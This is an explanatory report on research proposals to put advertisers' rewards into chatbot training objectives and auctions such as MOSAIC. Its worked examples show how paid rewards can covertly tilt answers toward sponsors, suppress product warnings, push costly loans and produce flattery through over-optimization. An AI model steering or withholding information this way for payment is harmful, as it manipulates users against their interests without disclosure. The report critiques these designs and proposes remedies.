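# Advertiser influence on chatbot answers through reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the risk of manipulation

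## How feedback training shapes answers and how advertising is sold

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a chatbot to give answers that people prefer. Developers ask people which of several answers is better, fit a scoring model to their choices, and adjust the chatbot until its answers score well. Some researchers have proposed adding advertisers' preferences to that score. Payment would then change what the chatbot writes and recommends, not just what appears beside its answer. So far these proposals consist of published mathematics and simulations. No company has documented selling influence this way, and the companies whose large chatbots carry advertising as of December 2026 say their ads are labelled and appear outside the answer.

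### Three ways to earn money from an answer

Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "Which running shoes should I buy?" The company that runs the chatbot could earn money by showing an ad next to the answer. Wu and Bao (2025), in *Advertising in AI systems*, call this a static advertisement. Every viewer sees the same picture or text, and the ad has no effect on the content around it, which here is the chatbot's answer.

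The company could instead give the model sponsored text when it answers. Chatbots already gather outside material, such as search results, before replying, and Wu and Bao describe adding an advertising request to that step. The system fetches ordinary documents and a sponsor's text in parallel, and the model writes a single reply from both. In their example, a user wants the best running shoes under $100, and a new shoe company pays to be mentioned among the established brands. Ads in answers can be clumsy. Feizi, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023), in *Online Advertisements with LLMs*, asked ChatGPT how a computer's processor and memory interact and got a plain explanation. When they asked it to promote a certain laptop in the same reply, it repeated the explanation and added a sentence about how well that laptop combines the two.

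The company could instead train the model itself to favour the sponsor, which is the method this report examines. No sponsored text then enters the conversation. The preference is stored in the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, and can affect any answer the model gives.

Supplying sponsored text and training the model are both forms of paid steering, since payment changes the answer itself. The change is much easier to measure with sponsored text, because the operator can run the question again without that text to get the no-payment baseline, which is the answer the same system would give if nobody had paid. To measure the effect of a trained preference, the operator needs a separate copy of the model that never went through the sponsor's training. Wu and Bao also want platforms to trace each part of an answer to its source so that they can disclose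 the paid parts, but a preference stored in the model's parameters has no source document to trace.

Marketers call paid content native advertising when it is written in the same form as the material around it, such as a sponsored article laid out like a newspaper's own reporting. An ad inside a chatbot's answer is native advertising because it is written as part of the answer. It may not look like a recommendation. Wu and Bao give the example of a coding assistant whose operator instructs it to use a commercial software package where a free one would do. They note that users could find such placements difficult to detect without disclosure.

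### From raters' choices to a reward

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer to the shoe question, and the user sees one answer drawn from that distribution. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, write the distribution as π(y | x), the probability of answer y given prompt x. Training changes these probabilities, so a trained preference for a sponsor could be modest. For example, a brand might lead 23 percent of answers instead of 10 percent, and a user who reads a single answer has no way to tell the difference.

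RLHF usually changes the probabilities in three stages, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Developers first teach a model the question-and-answer format from examples, then collect people's preferences between answers, and then train the model to increase a score based on those preferences. The best-known early version is InstructGPT, from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues describe it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. The contractors agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time.

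Developers then fit a reward model to the pairs. This is usually a language model with its final layer replaced, so that it outputs a single number r(x, y) for a prompt and an answer. The link between these numbers and the raters' choices is the Bradley-Terry model, an older statistical model of paired comparisons:

P(raters prefer y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

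If two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first is 50 percent. If the first scores one point higher, the chance is 73 percent, and if it scores three points higher, 95 percent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, by lowering −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) across all the pairs. Adding the same amount to every answer's score leaves the predictions unchanged, so a score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same question.

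An answer can also score highly and still be false. Lambert points out that the preferred answer in a pair is only better than the other one, and both may be wrong.

### Chasing the reward on a leash

In the last stage, the chatbot generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Left unchecked, this tends to go wrong because the reward model only approximates what people want. Lambert calls the typical pattern over-optimization, in which the reward keeps rising during training while the real quality of the answers peaks and then falls. Early chat models developed stock phrases, constant apologies and flattery this way.

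The standard remedy is a KL penalty (after the statisticians Kullback and Leibler). It is a cost that grows as the model's answer probabilities move away from those of a reference model, in ordinary RLHF the model as it stood before this stage. Training then maximizes

average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference model)

The KL term is the logarithm of the ratio of the trained model's probability for an answer to the reference model's, averaged over the answers the trained model gives. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to every answer, and large when the trained model often gives answers that the reference model would rarely give. The developer chooses β, which sets the strength of the penalty.

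An invented case with only two possible answers shows the effect of β. The reference model recommends an established shoe brand 90 percent of the time and a newcomer 10 percent of the time. The reward model gives the established-brand answer 1 point and the newcomer answer 2. Keeping the original shares gives an average reward of 1.1 with no KL penalty. Always recommending the newcomer raises the reward to 2 but produces a KL term of 2.3, so with β at 1 the net score falls to −0.3. The highest net score at that setting comes from raising the newcomer's share to about 23 percent. With β at 0.1 and the same rewards, the best share for the newcomer is above 99.9 percent.

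The penalty limits how far training moves the model from its starting point, whether or not the change is good for the user. The developer sets the penalty's weight, which the user never sees. Depending on that weight, the same reward can change the model's answers slightly or dominate them.

Ouyang and colleagues found that their raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to those of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters. RLHF has since become one of several training stages. For mathematics and code, developers now also use rewards based on checks that a program can run. But a question about which shoes to buy has no single correct answer to check against, so preference training still matters most for questions like that.

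Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. For the model that best satisfies the objective above, an answer's reward equals β times the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's probability under that model and its probability under the reference model, plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. Since only gaps between rewards matter in the Bradley-Terry formula, the shared term cancels, leaving a formula that uses only the two models' probabilities. Developers can therefore train directly on pairs of better and worse answers, raising the relative probability of the better one. Anyone who can label the pairs can set the reward, which Lambert stresses is still implicit in the trained model's probabilities.

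### Whose preferences the reward stands for

These formulas don't specify who rates the answers. In textbook reinforcement learning, the environment supplies the reward, and the designer of the learning system cannot change it. For example, a thermostat receives a point for keeping a room at the right temperature. In RLHF, the designer builds the reward, which Lambert counts as one of the main differences between the two settings. Developers already use this control. Most popular datasets for DPO-style training now contain judgments from another AI model instead of from humans, and the training works the same way.

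Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged, under the heading "Who are we aligning to?", that their procedure had fitted the model to the preferences of a particular group. The contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they followed instructions that OpenAI's researchers had written. The prompts came from OpenAI's business customers, whose interests could differ from those of their users. The researchers noted that a customer might want a model that maximizes time spent on its platform, which is not necessarily what the users want.

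An advertiser could also supply the preferences. If a shoe company marks which of two answers it would rather have customers read, or states a sum of money for each, the result is an advertiser reward, a number for how much an answer is worth to that advertiser. The Bradley-Terry formula, the KL penalty and DPO all work with this reward unchanged. A contractor who rates answers is at least trying to judge what the user would want, while the shoe company wants a sale. These aims coincide only when the company's shoes are the right ones for the user.

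Commercial preferences could also enter a model by accident. Many chatbots collect ratings from ordinary users, and Wu and Bao consider what happens when some of the rated answers contain sponsored text. If developers train on those answers unchanged, the model may learn to treat sponsored content as normal and stay biased after the campaign ends. If they remove the sponsored text, users' replies will refer to things that no longer appear in the conversation, and the model may learn to make things up. Wu and Bao argue that these effects are possible but offer no experiment to show how large they would be. Their argument suggests that a company that meant to supply sponsored text only at answering time could still end up with a model that favours sponsors.

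### How an auction sets the price of an ad

Online platforms mostly sell ads by auction, one showing at a time. In search advertising, as Feizi and colleagues describe it, companies bid on a keyword such as "running shoes". When someone searches for it, the platform decides how many ad slots to show and predicts each ad's click-through rate, the share of showings that end in a click. It then fills the slots with the ads that maximize the total of bid times click-through rate. The advertiser commonly pays only when someone clicks, so an ad's expected revenue per showing is the price per click multiplied by the chance of a click.

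Take a single slot and three invented shoe companies.

| Company | Bid per click | Predicted click-through rate | Bid × rate, per showing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | $2.00 | 5% | 10 cents |
| Birch | $3.00 | 3% | 9 cents |
| Cedar | $1.00 | 4% | 4 cents |

Alder wins although Birch bid more, because people click on Alder's ad more often. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the lowest amount that would still have matched the runner-up, not its own bid. Alder needs 9 cents per showing to match Birch, and people click on its ad 5 percent of the time, so it pays 9 cents divided by 5 percent, or $1.80, for each click.

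This rule makes the auction truthful, meaning that no bidder can gain by misstating what the outcome is worth to it. Suppose a click is worth $2.00 to Alder. It would pay the same price if it bid $5.00 or $1.90. If it bid $1.70, it would lose the slot and a profit of 20 cents per click. Now suppose a click is worth $3.00 to Birch, but it bids $4.00. Birch wins the slot but must match Alder's 10 cents per showing. That comes to $3.33 per click, so Birch loses 33 cents on each one.

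Truthful bids are useful to the seller too. If winners paid their own bids, Alder and Birch would each try to guess the lowest bid that would beat the other, and the slot would sometimes go to the company that guessed better instead of the one that valued it more. The seller would also know less about what its slots are worth. Truthful bidding is the best strategy when a single slot is sold, but the generalized second-price auction, the most common extension to several slots, loses this property. The more complicated Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction keeps it. Bidders must also trust the platform's predictions. If the platform raised Birch's predicted click-through rate from 3 to 3.3 percent, Alder's price would rise from $1.80 to $1.98 even if neither company changed its bid.

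This system is harder to apply to a chatbot's answers. A search platform can estimate an ad's click-through rate because it shows the same ad to many people. Feizi and colleagues point out that a model may work a product into its text differently for every question, which leaves the platform much less data to learn from. A badly placed mention can also spoil the answer, so they propose that the platform predict the user's satisfaction as well as clicks. Advertisers would also find it hard to decide what to bid, because the value of a mention depends on its wording, which may not exist yet when they have to bid. A shoe brand would presumably pay more for "the best choice for most runners" than for a place at the end of a list. To bid sensibly, it would need a way to value whole answers, including ones not yet written, which a reward model can provide.

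## Putting the advertiser's reward in the training objective

Once an advertiser can put a number on any answer, a platform can use that number where RLHF uses the raters' score. Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024), in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, set out the objective that results. In their running example, someone asks how to learn a musical instrument online. One advertiser sells online lessons, another sells instruments, and each would like the reply to lean its way. Advertiser i's reward for answer y to prompt x is rᵢ(x, y), and the platform looks for the answer probabilities π that maximize

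average of [r₁(x, y) + … + rₙ(x, y)] − τ × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The average is over the answers that π would give, and π_ref is the reference model. The weight τ has the same function as β in the RLHF objective.

Only the reward has changed, but it now represents advertisers' interests alone, so the user's interests can enter only through the KL penalty. Soumalias and colleagues explicitly use closeness to the reference model to represent "usefulness to the user", much as search engines limit the number of ad slots to protect their users.

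Several other proposals use similar objectives. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) covers the general case in which groups such as hospitals or company departments share one model. Training maximizes the sum of the groups' rewards, weighted by group size, minus a penalty for diverging from the initial model. *LLM-Auction* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese retailer Alibaba, multiplies each advertiser's bid by the predicted chance of a click and subtracts a KL penalty. *Marrying Pricing and Advertising with LLMs* (2026) uses a seller's revenue as the reward, but for a model that writes ad texts rather than a chatbot. All of this is still design work. As of May 2026, Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, knew of no publicly documented production system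 that auctions sponsored content inside the response text.

### The best distribution, step by step

The objective has an exact solution. The derivation below follows Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO. Write R(x, y) for the advertisers' total reward. The KL term is itself an average, of log(π / π_ref), so both parts of the objective fit under one average:

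average of [R(x, y) − τ log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))]

Now define a new distribution. Take each answer's reference probability, multiply it by exp(R/τ), and divide by whatever total Z(x) makes the results add up to 1:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(R(x, y) / τ) / Z(x)

Substituting π* into the objective turns it into

τ log Z(x) − τ × KL(π ‖ π*)

The platform cannot affect the first part, because Z depends only on the reference model, the rewards and τ. The KL term is never negative, and it is zero only when π and π* are the same. So the platform does best by giving answers with the probabilities in π*.

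Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the same formula as a belief update, in which the reference model is the starting belief about what a good answer looks like and the reward is the evidence that revises it. With advertiser rewards, what counts as evidence is that somebody would profit from the answer. They also show that without the KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-reward answer, so the model loses its variety.

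On their reading, the choice of a target distribution is separate from the method of reaching it. A platform could train the model toward the target, π*, as Zhao and colleagues propose to do with their own objective. It could also leave the model unchanged, generate several candidate answers and choose among them with the right probabilities, as in the mechanism of Soumalias and colleagues. The analysis below concerns the target, so it applies to either method to the extent that the method approximates π*.

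### An example with three answers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a user asks which running shoes to buy and the reference model gives one of three answers: a neutral comparison 70 percent of the time, a comparison that mentions the sponsor 25 percent of the time, and a recommendation of only the sponsor's shoes 5 percent of the time. The sponsor's rewards for these answers are 0, 1 and 3, respectively.

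With τ at 1, the multipliers are exp(0) = 1, exp(1) = 2.72 and exp(3) = 20.1. The products are 0.70, 0.68 and 1.00, which add up to 2.38. Dividing each product by that total gives the right-hand column below. With τ at 3, the first multiplier stays at 1 and the other two shrink to 1.40 and 2.72.

| Answer | Reward | Reference model | τ = 3 | τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral comparison | 0 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
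| Mentions the sponsor | 1 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Recommends only the sponsor | 3 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.42 |

At τ = 1, the hard sell changes from the rarest answer to the most common. The share of the answer that merely mentions the sponsor hardly changes, since its reward is close to the other answers' average. If the platform lowered τ to 0.5, the mention's share would fall to about 8 percent and the hard sell's would rise to 89 percent. A sponsor that is content with a mention at high τ would therefore get much stronger promotion at low τ, even with the same rewards.

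Measured against the no-payment baseline, which is also how Qiu and Mei measure commercial influence, payment raises the chance that the sponsor appears at all from 30 percent to 71 percent at τ = 1, and to 41 percent at τ = 3. The KL term comes to 0.68 in the first case and 0.04 in the second. (The unit is the nat, which is what KL comes out in when the logarithms are natural ones.)

Soumalias and colleagues also define the "social welfare" of a single answer as τ log π_ref(y | x) plus the advertisers' rewards. The logarithm is meant to represent the user. At τ = 1 the neutral comparison scores −0.36, the mention −0.39 and the hard sell 0.00, so the hard sell has the highest welfare. At τ = 3, with the same shoes and the same runner, the neutral comparison scores well above the other two.

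The solution depends only on differences between rewards, as with raters' scores, and on the ratio of reward to τ, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving τ. An advertiser that could exaggerate its rewards without paying could therefore in effect lower τ, which the platform is supposed to set. Sun and colleagues limit this by normalizing rewards, for example so that each group's favourite answer is worth exactly 1. But they prove that when nobody has to pay, a group can usually still gain by misreporting, for instance by understating the value of the answer it likes least.

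### Closeness is not welfare

Suppose a user asks for a loan and two are suitable on paper. The reference model recommends each of them half the time. One lender pays, and the platform moves the model to recommend that lender's loan 90 percent of the time. The KL cost is

0.9 × log(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1 / 0.5) = 0.37 nats

The penalty for moving the model all the way, so that it always recommends the paying lender, is log 2, or 0.69 nats. The penalty does not depend on how much money the user loses. Moving from 50 to 90 percent has a penalty of 0.37 nats whether the sponsored loan costs $50 or $5,000 more than the other. The user's expected extra cost rises from $25 to $45 in the first case and from $2,500 to $4,500 in the second.

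The penalty can also be large for a harmless change. Suppose the reference model writes 99 percent of its answers in paragraphs and 1 percent as lists, with the same content. Training it to write only lists incurs a penalty of log 100, or 4.6 nats, which is more than six times the penalty for sending every borrower to the expensive lender.

A defender of the design could reasonably reply that a good reference model would not have been split 50/50 between the loans. If it had recommended the cheaper loan 99 percent of the time, even a move to an even split would carry a penalty of 1.61 nats. This seems right, but the penalty protects the user only to the extent that the reference model already gives bad answers low probability. It offers little protection when the reference model gives both loans similar probabilities, perhaps because it lacks the facts or because the loans look alike in the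 documents it has processed. A paid nudge may well be most valuable to the lender in those cases.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, make a similar point about AI safety in general. They accept that a tight KL limit keeps very bad outcomes very unlikely if they are unlikely under the base policy (their term for the reference model). But they worry about base policies that only imitate someone trustworthy. They prove that a model can have a very small KL from the imitation and an infinite KL from the person it imitates. In the loan case, suppose a conscientious adviser would never recommend a certain predatory loan, but the reference model, trained on many such advisers, recommends it 1 percent of the time. Doubling that to 2 percent adds 0.004 nats of KL from the reference model. The KL from the adviser is infinite at either rate, because the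 adviser would never recommend the loan.

In RLHF, the KL penalty guards against errors in the reward model, which *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) calls its main purpose. This assumes that the reward roughly matches what people want. An advertiser's reward could measure the advertiser's goal perfectly and still conflict with the user's interest. Nobody designed the penalty to resolve such a conflict, and the loan example suggests that it is poorly suited to doing so.

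Some departures from the reference model may be good for the user. Qiu and Mei point out that people with limited time may benefit from a system that shows them relevant products, and they think the central problem is distinguishing such help from influence that conflicts with the user's interest. A sponsor's shoes might be the best ones for this runner, and the reference model might lack information about them. The KL penalty would be the same for a shift toward those shoes as for an equally large shift toward worse ones.

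In their experiments, Soumalias and colleagues measured a reply's usefulness to the user by the probability that the reference model assigns to it. The version of their system that takes advertisers into account when writing candidate replies scored lower than the reference model's own replies, though the gap narrowed as the system considered more candidates. Because this measure equates usefulness with closeness to the reference model, it can show that the system stays close to that model but not whether doing so is good for users.

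Training in rounds can move the model further from the original than the penalty in any one round suggests. Zhao and colleagues define their objective with the original model as the reference, but their training loss compares each round's model with the one from the round before. If every round fully solved the penalized problem against its predecessor and the rewards stayed the same, each round would multiply the probabilities by exp(R/τ) again. Three rounds at τ = 3 would then give the same result as one round at τ = 1, with the shoe sponsor's hard sell at 42 percent, although no single round had moved the model far. Real training will not follow this arithmetic exactly, but a promise to stay close to "the reference model" means little unless the platform says which model that is and keeps a copy of it.

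### When the reward comes from the advertiser's own model

The examples so far simply assumed some rewards. Soumalias and colleagues needed actual numbers for their experiments, and they got them from the relation behind DPO, in which a model's probabilities imply a reward. An advertiser can therefore hand over a language model instead of a list of valuations. In the experiments, advertiser i's reward is

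rᵢ(x, y) = log(πᵢ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

where πᵢ is the advertiser's model. An answer has a positive reward if the advertiser's model is more likely to give it than the reference model is, and a negative one if it is less likely.

The consequences of this choice are a derivation from the paper's definitions, not a finding that the paper reports. Put these rewards into the formula for π*. The exponential and the logarithm cancel, leaving

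π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 − n/τ) × [π₁(y | x) × … × πₙ(y | x)]^(1/τ)

where n is the number of advertisers and ∝ means "proportional to".

With one advertiser and τ = 1, the reference model's exponent is zero and π* is π₁, so the platform ends up with the advertiser's own model despite the penalty meant to protect the user. This happens because the log-ratio reward describes an advertiser that has already traded off profit against closeness to the reference model, with a weight of 1. A platform that uses the same weight solves the same problem and gets the same solution. The reference model keeps a positive exponent only if τ is greater than the number of advertisers.

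The main experiments used two advertisers and τ = 1, which makes the exponent on the reference model's probability −1. The paper also tests five and ten advertisers, with τ set to half the number of advertisers to keep the same balance, so the exponent is still −1. In all of these settings, the target distribution therefore divides by the reference model's probability. If the probabilities from the advertisers' models are held fixed, an answer that is more likely under the reference model gets a lower target probability.

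In an invented example, the reference model gives a neutral answer 80 percent of the time and recommends brand A and brand B 10 percent of the time each. Brand A's model gives the neutral answer 20 percent of the time, recommends A 70 percent of the time, and recommends B 10 percent of the time. Brand B's model has the same percentages with the two brands swapped.

| τ | Exponent on the reference model | Neutral | Brand A | Brand B |
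|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 3% | 48% | 48% |
| 2 | 0 | 27% | 36% | 36% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 55% | 22% | 22% |

At τ = 1, the combined model gives the neutral answer 3 percent of the time, while each advertiser's own model would give it 20 percent of the time. The neutral answer is a loss under each advertiser's reward, and at this setting the penalty cannot offset the two losses combined.

The result depends on how the advertisers' models were made. Soumalias and colleagues made theirs without training, by adding an instruction to the reference model, a version of Meta's Llama 2, to answer the question while advertising the company, with a few words on what it sells. Models made this way keep the reference model's grammar and most of its knowledge, which is presumably why the combined replies in the paper are readable and on topic despite the negative exponent. It also means that with a single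 advertiser at τ = 1, the target is just what the reference model would write if its prompt included an advertising instruction.

These rewards measure how much an answer sounds like an advertisement for the company, according to the model, and not sales. A real advertiser might report quite different rewards, and the exponent would then no longer follow from n and τ alone. So the criticism applies to the experimental setting, but not to every possible use of the objective. The derivation still shows that "balancing" advertisers against the reference model, as the paper describes τ = 1, can leave the reference model with no independent weight.

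Negative rewards let an advertiser pay to suppress unfavorable information. Suppose the reference model warns in 20 percent of its answers that a brand of guitar goes out of tune quickly, and the brand's own model does so in 0.2 percent. The log-ratio reward for the warning is −4.6. At τ = 1, this advertiser's reward alone divides the warning's weight by 100, before renormalization. The user would see an ordinary answer about guitars without the warning.

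### What would make the protection work

Soumalias and colleagues, who do not claim that τ = 1 is right for users, say that a platform can close the remaining gap between its replies and the reference model's by raising τ. The formula supports this, because as τ grows, every multiplier approaches 1 and payment stops affecting the replies. They add that revenue changes smoothly with τ, so a platform that sets it slightly too high loses only a little income, unlike an auctioneer, who can lose every bidder by setting a minimum price slightly too high.

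For this to protect users, τ has to rise with the advertisers' rewards. Suppose the lender's reward is 2.2 higher when the model recommends its loan. At τ = 1 the best distribution is 90/10 in the lender's favour, and at τ = 10 it is about 55/45. But if the lender earned ten times as much on each loan and its reward advantage were 22, the split would be 90/10 again even at τ = 10. Loans are worth more to advertisers than running shoes, and bad advice about them also costs the user more, so a single τ for all topics protects users least on the topics where they can lose the most. Rewards from different advertisers also add up, which is why the paper raised τ when it tested more of them.

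Capping the rewards would help. If the gap between the highest and lowest total reward is never more than B, the formula guarantees that no answer's probability rises or falls by more than a factor of exp(B/τ). A platform that kept B to a tenth of τ could promise that payment never makes any answer more than about 11 percent likelier, so an answer the model used to give 10 percent of the time could rise to 11.1 percent at most. An outside auditor with a copy of the reference model could check this. The cap would limit the amount of influence but not its direction, though it is much more definite than a promise to stay "close to the reference model".

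The obstacle to raising τ is that the platform sells influence. In the running-shoe example, the sponsor's average reward is 0.40 with no payment, 1.55 at τ = 1 and 0.64 at τ = 3, so raising τ from 1 to 3 removes about four fifths of what the sponsor gains by taking part. In *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of a platform that sells both ads and subscriptions, limits on advertising reduce commercial interference but also reduce the revenue that can make it worthwhile to provide a good chatbot. Depending on the numbers, users could conceivably be worse off with a very high τ and a weaker chatbot. A platform choosing τ for its own profit has no particular reason to choose the value that is best for users.

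The platform also controls which candidate answers are available. In the system of Soumalias and colleagues, a model run by the platform writes the candidates, and the platform can impose constraints on them. The paper's example is a maximum length, but constraints could also exclude false statements or unsuitable loans. In the mathematical description of such hard rules by Korbak and colleagues, a forbidden answer gets probability zero and the others keep their relative proportions. This has an advantage over a penalty, because a high enough bid could outweigh a penalty but no bid can make a forbidden answer appear.

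Filtering requires a test that can identify bad answers. That may be feasible for false claims about a product. It is much harder in the loan example, where either recommendation may be acceptable on its own and the harm lies in giving the expensive one to nine borrowers out of ten, which can't be detected by checking one answer at a time. In the proposed system, the platform also uses its control over candidate answers partly to benefit advertisers. It tells the model to try to mention them because the reference model would otherwise almost never name their brands. If the influence is trained into the model, there may be no list of candidates to filter when the user asks, so the platform would have to apply its rules during training or to the finished answer.

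The most direct remedy is to put the user back into the reward. Let u(x, y) be the value of the answer to the user and λ the weight it receives. The solution becomes

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp([R(x, y) + λ × u(x, y)] / τ)

When the objective also rewards user welfare, the model's recommendation depends on how much the expensive loan harms the user. For the lender with the reward advantage of 2.2, at τ = 1, a weighted harm of 2.2 cancels the advantage and the model stays at 50/50. If the weighted harm is 4.4, the model recommends the expensive loan only 10 percent of the time, so the user gets better advice than the reference model would have given. The penalty can then return to its original purpose of guarding against errors.

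Some newer proposals include the user's interests in the objective. *Incentive-Aware Multi-Fidelity Optimization for Generative Advertising in Large Language Models* (2026) adds user satisfaction to the advertisers' value and scores that satisfaction with a language model fine-tuned to stand in for the user. *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026) adds a user-utility term to the platform's revenue, so that pushing a brand too hard incurs a larger penalty when it degrades the answer. Zhao and colleagues also mention "user experience", but the term in their objective only penalizes answers that break rules on inserting ads, and an ad for an overpriced loan could satisfy all of those rules.

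*Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (2026) sets a minimum bid to exclude any ad that would reduce total welfare. The minimum equals the expected welfare of the unsponsored content divided by the ad's relevance, which should keep out ads that have little to do with the question. But an advertiser with enough money can clear any minimum, and the minimum is lower for more relevant ads, including an ad for an expensive loan when the user wants a loan.

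Whether a user reward works depends on what u measures. A borrower may be satisfied with a clear, friendly answer and never learn that another loan was $5,000 cheaper, so a model of user satisfaction would miss this harm. The platform would need to estimate how well the recommendation served the user, for example by comparing the loan's total cost with that of the best available alternative. That is possible for loans and perhaps for shoes, but it is hard to see what the equivalent would be for choosing a school or a therapy.

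Such an estimate will contain errors, so the results of Kwa and colleagues apply directly. They prove that if a reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are not very rare, a model can reach an arbitrarily high reward while staying very close to the reference model and being no more useful. Bounding the reward prevents this worst case. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true usefulness, optimization improves the answers. The two open reward models they examined looked light-tailed, which is mildly reassuring, although Kwa and colleagues doubt that the errors are independent in practice.

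In all of these designs, the platform also chooses λ, the weight given to a loss to the user relative to a gain to the advertiser. Each increase in λ leaves the platform with less influence to sell.

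## Auctions that sell influence over the answer

A platform that sells influence over an answer has to learn what that influence is worth to each advertiser, and its prices should give nobody a reason to exaggerate. *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2023) started this line of research with an auction that sells a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The intended use was a space reserved for commercial content, such as a panel in a chatbot's interface, though the method could merge other texts too.

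Each advertiser submits a language model that writes the way the advertiser likes, along with a single number as its bid. At every step, the platform averages the models' probabilities for the next token, weighted by the bids, and draws the token from that average. In a demonstration with two advertisers, changing the bids gradually shifted the text from an ad for one, through a joint ad, to an ad for the other. As in a second-price auction, an advertiser pays the critical bid, at which the auction would switch from a token the advertiser likes less to one it likes more.

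Soumalias and colleagues point out several problems with this design. An airline might pay for every word of "For the cheapest flights to Hawaii, book via" and then lose the next token, which would have been its name. Advertisers also pay more for longer texts. And the auction relies on them to submit their models honestly. Dütting and colleagues assumed this honesty because they thought it impractical for an advertiser to steer a whole text by distorting single tokens.

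At any one step, though, it can be easy for a bidder to distort the average. Suppose a music school wants the next word to be "lessons" 60 percent of the time and "books" 40 percent, a rival wants 20 and 80 percent, and both bid the same amount. The average gives "lessons" 40 percent. If the school instead submits a model that always writes "lessons", the average rises to the 60 percent it wanted, with no change in its bid.

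### MOSAIC: choosing among finished answers

Soumalias and colleagues sell whole answers instead. Their mechanism, MOSAIC, pursues the objective from the previous section without retraining any model. For each question, the platform takes three steps:

1. It has a model write M candidate answers.
2. It obtains every advertiser's reward for every candidate and adds them up.
3. It gives each candidate a weight and returns one at random, with chances proportional to the weights.

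The weight of a candidate y is

exp(R(x, y) / τ) × π_ref(y | x) / π_gen(y | x)

where R is the total reward and π_gen is the model that wrote the candidates. This is a copy of the reference model with the added instruction to mention the advertisers. The ratio at the end of the formula corrects for this by lowering the weight of answers that the instruction made more common.

The running-shoe example shows how the correction works. The reference model gave its three answers 70, 25 and 5 percent of the time, and the sponsor's rewards for them were 0, 1 and 3. Suppose the instructed copy gives these answers 20, 40 and 40 percent of the time, and five draws happen to match those shares. With τ at 1:

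| Answer | Candidates | Reward factor | Correction | Total weight | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral comparison | 1 | 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 29% |
| Mentions the sponsor | 2 | 2.72 | 0.625 | 3.4 | 29% |
| Recommends only the sponsor | 2 | 20.1 | 0.125 | 5.0 | 42% |

The chances are the same as in the exact solution. Real draws will not match the shares so neatly, but Soumalias and colleagues prove that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√M as M grows.

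The correction cannot bring back an answer that the copy never generated, which matters to the user when there are few candidates. In this example, five draws contain no neutral answer about 33 percent of the time, and the platform must then return an ad. With 20 draws, that happens about 1 percent of the time. But if the instruction worked so well that only 1 percent of candidates were neutral, even 20 draws would contain no neutral answer 82 percent of the time.

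### Why the standard auction fails and what MOSAIC charges

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction is the usual way to get truthful bids in a complicated sale. The platform picks the outcome with the highest total value and charges each bidder for the loss it causes the others. Here the platform would have to find the best answer, or the best distribution over answers, for every question, which is not computationally feasible. If it uses an approximation instead, VCG no longer guarantees truthful bids.

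In an invented example, brand A values three possible answers at 5, 4 and 0, and brand B values them at 0, 4 and 5. The second answer has the highest total, 8. To save time, the platform checks only each brand's favourite. If both brands report honestly, it finds two answers, each with a total value of 5, and A makes no profit from either. If A claims to value the second answer at 6, the platform checks and picks that answer. A pays 1, because B gets 4 instead of the 5 it would have had without A, and A makes a profit of 3. This lie does no harm, but a platform whose bidders gain by lying can't rely on their reports.

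MOSAIC's payments work for any list of candidates, however incomplete. An advertiser's expected payment is its average reported reward for the returned answer minus

τ × log(average of exp(rᵢ / τ) over the candidates)

where the second average uses the chances that the candidates would have had if advertiser i had stayed out. Rearranging the formula gives a simpler description. Each advertiser pays τ times the KL divergence between the candidates' chances with it and without it, so it pays for how far it moves the answer.

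In the shoe example, the sponsor pays 0.68 if it reports its rewards honestly. The next table shows what happens if it instead reports half or double its real rewards.

| Report | Chance of the hard sell | Real value to the sponsor | Payment | Value minus payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the real rewards | 17% | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| The real rewards | 42% | 1.55 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Double the real rewards | 89% | 2.74 | 2.37 | 0.38 |

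The sponsor does best by reporting its rewards honestly. Exaggerating them makes the answer much more promotional, but the sponsor pays more for the extra influence than it is worth. Under this payment rule, an advertiser can no longer get the effect of a lower τ for free by inflating its rewards.

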